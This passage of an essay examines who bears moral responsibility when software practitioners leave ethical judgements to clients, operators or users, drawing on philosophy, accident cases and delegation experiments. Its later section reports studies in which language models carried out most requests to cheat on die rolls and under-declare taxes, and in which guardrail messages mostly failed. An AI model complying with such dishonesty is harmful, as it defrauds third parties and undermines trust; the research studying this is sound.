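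Feinberg's approach makes responsibility a matter of degree, which is awkward for a jury that has to convict or acquit. This is less of a problem outside court, where we can blame the practitioner a little for a fairly predictable approval.

### What the recipient needs

Hart and Honoré's idea of a free, deliberate and informed act suggests what a person needs before a decision is really his. It does not show that he is the right person to make it, since a burglar can act freely too. A good hand-off therefore requires that the recipient have:

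1. authority, meaning a right to decide this question for the people it affects;
2. information about what the system does, what it leaves out and what he is expected to judge;
3. time to consider the results before they take effect; and
4. a real power to refuse them, without a penalty that would make refusal unrealistic.

A judge usually has all of these, which is one reason why a barrister can leave the verdict to the court.

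The transport manager has authority over the rounds, but he can't waive breaks that the law guarantees, and his agreement doesn't count as the drivers'. If sixty rounds appear on his screen at ten to six and the vans leave at six, he has ten seconds to check each one. His power to refuse depends on whether the software lets him change a round and whether his own boss will complain about the extra kilometres.

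The practitioner can improve some of this by having the planner mark every round longer than nine hours. If there are six of them, the manager can spend a hundred seconds on each instead of ten. But the practitioner has to choose the nine-hour figure, so she can't arrange a good hand-off without making a moral judgement of her own, though it is a modest one that the manager can correct.

A hand-off that works at first can also deteriorate. Bellenguez and colleagues observe that firms often keep a person involved to guarantee that decisions are ethical, then give him software that discourages questions and makes exceptions difficult to enter. He comes to know the drivers' problems mainly through the software, which shows only what its designers thought to include. Bellenguez and colleagues call this ethical deskilling, in which experienced managers lose the habit of examining each case and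 new ones never acquire it. This is an argument, not a study of real managers, but it suggests that the practitioner should not assume that someone who understood the planner's limits in its first month still understands them three years later.

Bellenguez and colleagues also see a risk in giving the manager more control. If the planner estimates how tired each driver will be, the manager may still decide that something else matters more. A practitioner who wants the manager to make the judgement has to accept that he may decide differently than she would.

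### When each side thinks the other is checking

A manager with enough time and authority to make a moral judgement still won't make it if he doesn't know that it is his to make. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that nobody takes responsibility for some questions, because the analyst and the decision-maker each assume that the other is covering them. This warning is hard to act on because the two know different things. The analyst works in advance, from general rules, on cases she will never see. The decision-maker has what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which he has learned from dealing with awkward customers and tired drivers, and he can't write most of it down for her. She may therefore sincerely believe that unusual cases are his responsibility, while he believes that she is responsible for anything the software handles.

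Three people who rely on each other to catch dangerous rounds can miss far more of them than one careful person working alone. Suppose the practitioner, a tester and the manager could each spot 80% of dangerous rounds by checking carefully, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If each instead relies on the other two and only glances at the rounds, so that each spots just 20% of the dangerous ones, the chance that all three miss one is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. One careful person who knew that nobody else was checking would miss only 20%.

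The problem grows when many firms use the same program. The practitioner can't consult every manager who will use it, since some of them don't have the job yet. With a navigation app for the public, there may be no professional to hand the judgement to. A motorist who follows the app down a quiet street can't tell that thousands of others are doing the same, and Bellenguez and colleagues question whether "decision-maker" is the right word for such a person. The practitioner has no political mandate to decide how much traffic the street's residents should put up with. Bellenguez and colleagues conclude that society as a whole has to set the limits. That may be correct for traffic, but it leaves open what the practitioner should do until society acts.

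### Building on another company's model

Companies also hand judgements to each other. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' appointments. One organisation trains a general language model, and the app's developer adapts it using data from two hospitals. The first organisation could say that it knows nothing about these patients and must leave the app's developer to decide whether the summaries are safe.

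This is partly reasonable, because the app's developer has authority over its own product and can compare the summaries with what the doctors said. But the developer usually knows only about the components it uses directly, not about what went into them. If some of the same data had already gone into the general model, the adapted model might be overconfident about those cases, and the developer would have no reason to look for the problem.

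The app's developer also has limited power to refuse. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which stay intact when taken apart, with a blended soup. A finished AI model is more like the soup, since nobody can easily separate what each component contributed. The app's developer may be unable to undo its supplier's choices except by changing supplier, and the app may start to behave differently when the supplier updates the general model.

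Hopkins and colleagues support their account with mathematical results and experiments on two problems. In one, a company must explain the recommendations of a hiring tool that relies on other companies' models. It can't probe those models as it would its own, so it has to base its explanation on their makers' explanations. The final explanation was less faithful when the chain of companies was longer and wider.

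The other problem is that when the original model satisfied certain definitions of fairness, the companies that adapted it faced a different trade-off between fairness and performance. Hopkins and colleagues do not conclude from this that the maker should ignore fairness, since ignoring it would also affect everyone who builds on the model.

The maker of a general model can therefore leave the app's developer to judge how well the model summarises appointments, but not to judge features of the model that the developer can neither see nor change. The maker could improve the hand-off by disclosing more about its training data and announcing updates early enough for customers to test them.

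When a summary harms a patient, the same mixing of components makes the fault hard to isolate and correct. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that the remedy people get depends partly on their position and power in the market. A small company that rents its model from a very large one may be responsible to its patients for a fault it cannot persuade its supplier to fix.

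Developers can also hand judgements to individual users, particularly when they build agents, which are AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) point out in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that an agent's choices depend on its attitude to risk as well as its goal. For example, one bet on a fair coin might gain 10 points on heads and lose 1 on tails, while another gains 1,000,010 points on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Hardly any human would treat these bets as equal, but an agent that maximises the average will, because both are worth 4.5 points on average.

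The developer could design the agent to copy each user's attitude to risk, or choose one attitude for everybody. A user who told the agent that she enjoys long shots has some responsibility if it loses her money on one. But if she asked only for the best return and the developer chose the attitude to risk, the developer cannot fairly say that she accepted the gamble.

### The person who has to step in

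Developers often respond to worries about automation by giving a human the power to override the system. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this person can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The blame then falls on the nearest human and spares the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

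One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. According to Elish, the operators knew the system was malfunctioning but had too little information and authority to correct it. Newspapers reported the accident as human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also said the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

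Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

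The pilots nominally had enough time to recover from the stall, and doing so should have been fairly simple. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. Elish cites research showing that people pay less attention and lose their skills when automation does most of the work. Pilots who have to take over only in emergencies are therefore least prepared when they are needed. American regulations nevertheless make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, they can find fault only with the pilot.

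In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Its software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they did not work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver at the wheel was looking down until just before the impact. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

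Elish does not claim that these people did nothing wrong, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. By then, months of investigation had traced the fault to the software. Her examples are too few to show how often operators take undeserved blame, but they show that a person who can override a system may be in no position to do it well.

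The courier firm's drivers could become a crumple zone too. Suppose the planner's terms of use require drivers to take whatever rest they need, but its schedules leave no time for any. If a driver falls asleep and hits a cyclist, the police will find he broke the rule. He knew he was tired, and he had permission to stop. But if the firm sacks drivers who finish late, he had no real power to refuse the schedule, so the practitioner who wrote the rest rule has not handed him the judgement about rest.

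### Many hands

It can also be hard to tell who is to blame within a large organisation. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government, where many officials contribute to each policy. Reinhart, in *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, considers it a key problem for people who work with data, since they are unlikely to use data ethically if none of them feels responsible for the system they are helping to build.

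The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 article that Elish summarises, listing many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Her examples of many hands include the Therac-25, a machine that involved so many programmers, executives and others that it was hard to see what the key people had done.

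Thompson preferred to look at what each person contributed to the harm, and at whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no way of knowing about the harm. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that leaves out what each member did.

Suppose a junior engineer at the software company tests the planner and finds several fourteen-hour rounds. He tells his manager, who replies that they must deliver the software on Friday and can fix the long rounds in the next version. The engineer did not choose the objective and reported what he found, so he deserves little blame, though he could perhaps have pressed harder. His manager deserves much more, because she knew about the long days and could have asked for a delay. The company is also responsible, because it set a deadline that left no time for fixing problems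 and so made her decision tempting.

The engineer's blame is small because of what he knew and what he could control, not because his manager's is large. If it turned out that somebody had shown the manager false test results, she would deserve less blame, but he would not deserve more. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing that responsibility "is not a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out".

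In most legal contexts, a person who is only one of the causes of a harm can be responsible for all of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hunters independently shoot a man at the same moment and kill him, and each is fully responsible for his death. An employer's liability can also add to the employee's instead of replacing it.

Compensation differs from moral blame because it is a fixed sum. The jury in K.G.M.'s case split her compensation between Meta and YouTube, so a larger share for one company would have meant a smaller share for the other. But the fact that Meta was treating her badly too does not mean YouTube treated her any better.

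Bellenguez and colleagues say that individual responsibility is diluted when harms come from the combined actions of a whole society. This is true if they mean that no single person could have prevented the harm. A practitioner may also be less to blame if her coworkers keep information from her, take decisions out of her hands or threaten her job. But the number of people involved does not by itself make her less to blame.

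### Warning, watching and refusing

After a good hand-off, the practitioner usually still knows more about the system than the person who received the judgement, so she still has duties. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing, published a new code of ethics in 2018, and several of its clauses apply to her.

The practitioner has a duty to warn. Clause 1.3 requires "full disclosure of all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems" to the appropriate parties, who include more than the client. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* reports that the code also gives computing professionals a special responsibility to provide objective evaluations to employees, users and the public. If she tells the transport manager but not the drivers about the long days, she has arguably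 met only part of this duty.

She also has a duty to keep monitoring the planner after it is sold. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes the ACM code, under which a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". This is difficult if she can no longer observe the planner once the courier firm has bought it. She would have to plan for this before the sale, for example by asking for a contract that requires the firm to report the drivers' hours every month. If the reports show that the planner is causing unintended harm, the ACM expects the people responsible to undo or reduce it as far as they can.

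The code requires a professional who sees signs of danger to report them. She may have to "blow the whistle" if leaders do nothing, but the code also warns that careless reports can do harm and tells professionals to assess the situation first. The code goes further than the American engineers' ruling of 1961, which required engineers to point out hazards but otherwise left the business decision to their employer. The junior engineer who found the fourteen-hour rounds has made his first report. If his manager ignores it, he could take it to someone above her. Only a much more serious danger, or much more resistance, would justify going to a newspaper.

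According to Xconomy, the ACM code urges companies and individual staff to reduce the ill effects of their technology and, if they can't, to refrain from marketing some products. It does not say how bad the effects must be before a product should be held back. The code describes itself as "not an algorithm" for solving ethical problems. Saylor Academy's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, a course page that reproduces the code, asks students whether anyone will ever enforce it. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but people don't need to be members to write software.

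A practitioner who considers refusing may also think that the company would give the work to someone else. This can be a good reason to stay. If resigning would cost her family its income and do nothing for the drivers, she may help the drivers more by staying and arguing for a limit on hours. But the fact that someone else would write the harmful version does not excuse her for writing it, just as neither hunter can excuse himself by saying the other's bullet would have been enough.

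## Whether leaving morals out changes how people behave

People who want practitioners to concentrate on the objective usually assume that leaving the moral judgement to someone else changes only who makes it. If so, the courier firm's transport manager will be as reluctant to exhaust his drivers when he uses a planner as he was when he drew up the rounds by hand. Experimenters have tested whether people behave worse when they pass a task to a machine or another person, and interviewers have asked practitioners whose job they think it is to make the moral judgement.

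### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people could earn a little more by lying. In Study 1, 597 Americans each watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

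The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. The second group wrote the program a rule for each of the six numbers. The third trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples, in which the reports were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The fourth set the program's goal with a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

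The program used the dial setting to calculate a total between 35 and 60, then changed randomly chosen rolls until all the rolls added up to that total. People who used the dial therefore decided how much the program would misreport, but not which rolls it would change.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 801 people and let them report the rolls themselves if they preferred. About half chose the program, and their results were very similar to those in Study 1:

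| How people reported | What they had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Report a false number | About 95% |
| By writing rules | Write a rule such as "if 1, report 6" | About 75% |
| By choosing examples | Pick a set with inflated reports | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | Turn the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. People often pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as liars. Someone who writes "if 1, report 6" knows he is asking for a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell himself he only stated a preference and the program did the rest. Likewise, someone can tell a route planner to minimise distance without instructing it to cut the driver's lunch break.

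This explains why people cheated more as the instructions became vaguer, but not why honesty had already fallen from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which left them little to deny. The researchers had not expected that drop. They had expected more people to choose the program when its instructions were vague, but about half chose it in every group. They also asked participants about feelings such as guilt and found no clear pattern, so they haven't shown directly that the dial eased anyone's conscience.

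The dial clearly increased cheating, but I would not conclude that 85% of the people who used it set out to lie, because some who chose a middle position may have seen it as a fair compromise. The share counted as honest was close to the 14% that random choices would produce, since the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest. But people were not choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated did so as much as they could. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice what chance would produce. The main results also held when the researchers compared the totals people reported.

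These participants lacked engineering training, and they differ from practitioners in other ways too. They kept the money themselves, though it was never more than 25 extra cents, and they could see from the dial that profit and accuracy were in conflict. A practitioner who never thought of drivers' breaks had no such reminder and probably gets no share of the savings. The participants are more like a client who orders the cheapest possible rounds and prefers not to know how the software finds them.

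### Agents that seldom refuse

Few people give orders with a dial, and in Study 3, 390 people instead wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. The participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, while outside raters put the figure at 40%. Both figures are well below the rate for the dial, and people did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human. So people do not always ask a machine for more dishonesty than they would ask of a person, and having to spell out what they want seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

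The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, and to OpenAI's GPT-4. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The difference remained when people received the instructions meant for the chatbot and the chatbot received those meant for people. At these rates, replacing human agents with GPT-4 would more than double the number of requests for maximum cheating that are carried out, even if people made no more of them.

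In Study 4, participants earned an income by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared it and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so lying about their income cost the charity money. On average, they wanted a chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. When told to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and the chatbot 61%.

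However, the human agents were no more likely than the chatbot to be completely honest. In the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, humans and the chatbot each declared the full income in response to 35% of these requests, but humans declared part of the income in 39% of their responses, compared with 4% for the chatbot. Many people who disliked the instruction evidently compromised instead of refusing. The researchers excluded 257 of the 993 people they had recruited to write tax instructions, mostly for misunderstanding the task, so the results describe only those who understood it.

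The researchers then added a message to try to stop four language models from cheating on the die rolls. One version reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. Another said misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest forbade misreporting under any circumstances. The researchers put each message either at the end of the user's instructions or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes and users normally don't see.

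Without any message, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for maximum cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's instructions. That placement is impractical, since a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a ban on cheating. The ban also named the exact lie, and developers can name only the harms they have thought of. The ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best in the tax experiment too, though other messages in that position also made every model except Llama mostly honest.

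All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current models may refuse more often or less often. This doesn't affect the results for the dial, because the program behind it was not a language model.

### Getting another person to do it

Economists had already found that people behave more selfishly when another person acts for them. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Participants tended to hire the agents who gave away the least, so they never had to tell anyone to be mean. Similarly, when Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by its past reports, people preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. A client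 could do the same by choosing whichever developer's planner produces the cheapest rounds, without asking why they are cheap.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people who delegate also escape punishment. One player could divide money equally among four people, give more to himself and a second player at the expense of the other two, or let the second player choose. The second player gained just as much from the unequal division, so the first could guess which one he would pick. The other two could then punish either the first or the second player. Delegating did shift responsibility to the second player, and the prospect of this gave players a strong motive to delegate.

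Blame can even shift to someone who couldn't have produced a fair result. In Oexl (2013), *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, an intermediary could choose only between two unfair divisions. Players who acted selfishly through the intermediary still received less punishment and kept more money than players who did so directly. The intermediary received more punishment than when the first player made the choice, but not if the intermediary could only start a random draw. A courier who must either finish late or drive tired may become a moral crumple zone in the same way.

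Using a go-between doesn't always help. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, a spokesperson announced some unfair decisions made by somebody else. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more, because of how the spokespersons delivered the news. A company that has a public relations officer explain its algorithm might therefore make things worse for itself.

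Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them. In a collective risk dilemma, a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough between them, so a selfish player can lose too. The incentives are different when the person who delegates keeps the gains and someone else bears the loss.

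None of these experiments shows who deserves blame. Bartling and Fischbacher measured whom people punish, and people can punish the wrong person, just as they can be wrong about whether Knobe's chairman harmed the environment intentionally. If the first player knew what the second would do, we may think he deserved as much blame as if he had chosen the unequal division himself. Most people turned the dial towards profit, but that doesn't excuse any of them. It suggests that the temptation was hard to resist or easy to overlook, which might make us judge them less harshly, but what a particular person knew and intended still matters.

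### What practitioners say about their own responsibility

In interviews, people who build AI systems were similarly ready to place responsibility elsewhere. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. All of them considered ethics important to their work. They accepted some responsibility but assigned much of it to lawmakers, employers, clients, users and even the machines.

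One AI practitioner said that data scientists are told to maximise profit or clicks, or to make a game as addictive as possible, with no moral guidance. A company can then find its advertisements on a neo-Nazi site because they get many clicks there, though nobody wanted to support the site. Another practitioner said of Facebook's privacy violations that when the main motive was to increase clicks and advertising, "you didn't have to think about any other consequences."

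The practitioners' comments about clients also suggest that many hand-offs of moral judgement fail because the client lacks information. One practitioner said that what to do is ultimately up to the client. Another said that accountability never comes up with clients because "they don't understand what they don't understand". Such a client may not realise there is a moral judgement to make, let alone that the practitioner has left it to them.

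For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm but almost always thought someone outside their team should deal with it. One who built demonstrations of translation software expected the next engineer to know about bias and said the "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. A researcher who had found a new way to optimise models saw no particular danger in it, because people could abuse any machine learning method. Widder and Nafus reply that his method would help people pursue harmful aims more efficiently.

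Widder and Nafus attribute much of this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Large programs would be very hard to build without it. But Widder and Nafus argue that engineers also learn from it to set aside the people their work affects, as if those people were another part of the program.

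The same engineers noticed harm more easily outside their role. One found it hard to answer acquaintances who asked whether working on AI meant helping drones kill people. This suggests that engineers overlook such questions because of the job, not because they lack a conscience. But without a comparison group, the interviews can't show that modularity makes engineers less concerned about harm, since people who dislike moral questions may prefer jobs where those questions don't come up.

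One engineer described a potential client who wanted software to track objects in videos of garment workers. In the videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the software would follow their movements and treat a worker taking a break as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only one who had inspected the data. The workers were lucky that she did, but stalling gave the client no reason to reconsider, and the client could have taken the job to another developer.

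Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022), in *Not in my AI*, interviewed 40 people who developed prediction software for American health care, recruited between July 2019 and July 2020. The researchers list eight ways in which some developers distanced themselves from possible harm. These developers said, for example, that doctors' unaided judgement was worse, that regulation would prevent harm, that the clinician made the final decision, or that it was not their job. Other developers accepted that their design choices could hurt patients, and hardly anyone made both kinds of statement.

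Nichol and colleagues classify the distancing statements as moral disengagement, but some of those statements could be true. A clinician who examines the patient and is free to ignore the software does make the decision. The researchers don't claim to know what psychological process led to the statements. They also didn't ask about responsibility directly, so someone who didn't mention it may still have thought about it a good deal.

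The developers who accepted responsibility raise a different concern, that they may build their own values into a public system. One said that data scientists have "tremendous powers" because their colleagues don't understand how to set a threshold, and described setting it to favour paying claims from patients over refusing them. That choice is humane, but the argument from legitimacy still applies to it. Another developer's team had steered colleagues away from predicting costs, the proxy that caused the racial bias Obermeyer and colleagues found. Few of the others who saw a moral problem described doing anything about it.

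All these interviewees volunteered, and most of what we know about their conduct comes from their own accounts. They also spoke before chatbots became widely used. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier set of interviews, agrees with them on the main point. It reports that even developers committed to preventing harm left the main responsibility to users, although one who worked on health care felt directly responsible for some users' well-being.

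More recent publications describe the same pattern but add less new evidence than their number suggests. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* reviews earlier work and lists modularity and a lack of power to act among four common barriers to responsible practice. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* and *No One to Blame* (2026) describe the problem of many hands between and within companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that people take responsibility only for the components they control, but it cites Widder and Nafus for this, so it doesn't independently confirm their finding.

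### Can the judgement still be divided?

The die-roll experiments don't show that the person who sets an objective must also judge the results, because nobody was assigned to judge them before the program's reports determined the payment. People who favour dividing the work want a client, a court or a legislature to do that job. A fair test of their proposal would let people set the dial but have someone who gains nothing from cheating check the reports and reject false ones. If people then turned the dial back towards accuracy, dividing the work would look much safer.

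The experiments make it harder to assume that a client will apply his morals unprompted when a practitioner writes the objective. The transport manager might never tell a dispatcher to cancel a driver's lunch but might readily ask for the shortest rounds. The practitioner can reduce this risk by asking him, before she writes the objective, whether he would accept a driver working a fourteen-hour day to save 100 metres. He would then have to state the trade-off, as the people who wrote rules for the die did. Köbis and colleagues similarly recommend avoiding ways of instructing machines that make it easier for people to claim ignorance. The experiments offered people only cents, so they don't show whether a plain question would restrain a company with millions at stake.

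The behaviour of the human agents in Study 3 is also a reason for practitioners to keep some of the judgement. The agents had no special knowledge or authority, but they refused more than half of the requests for maximum cheating, even though refusing could cost them money. A practitioner who builds whatever a client lawfully asks for, without comment, removes that resistance, and her software won't replace it. But the agents were refusing to lie about a die roll, which almost everyone considers wrong, so their example doesn't support practitioners acting on more contested ideals, such as favouring drivers with children.
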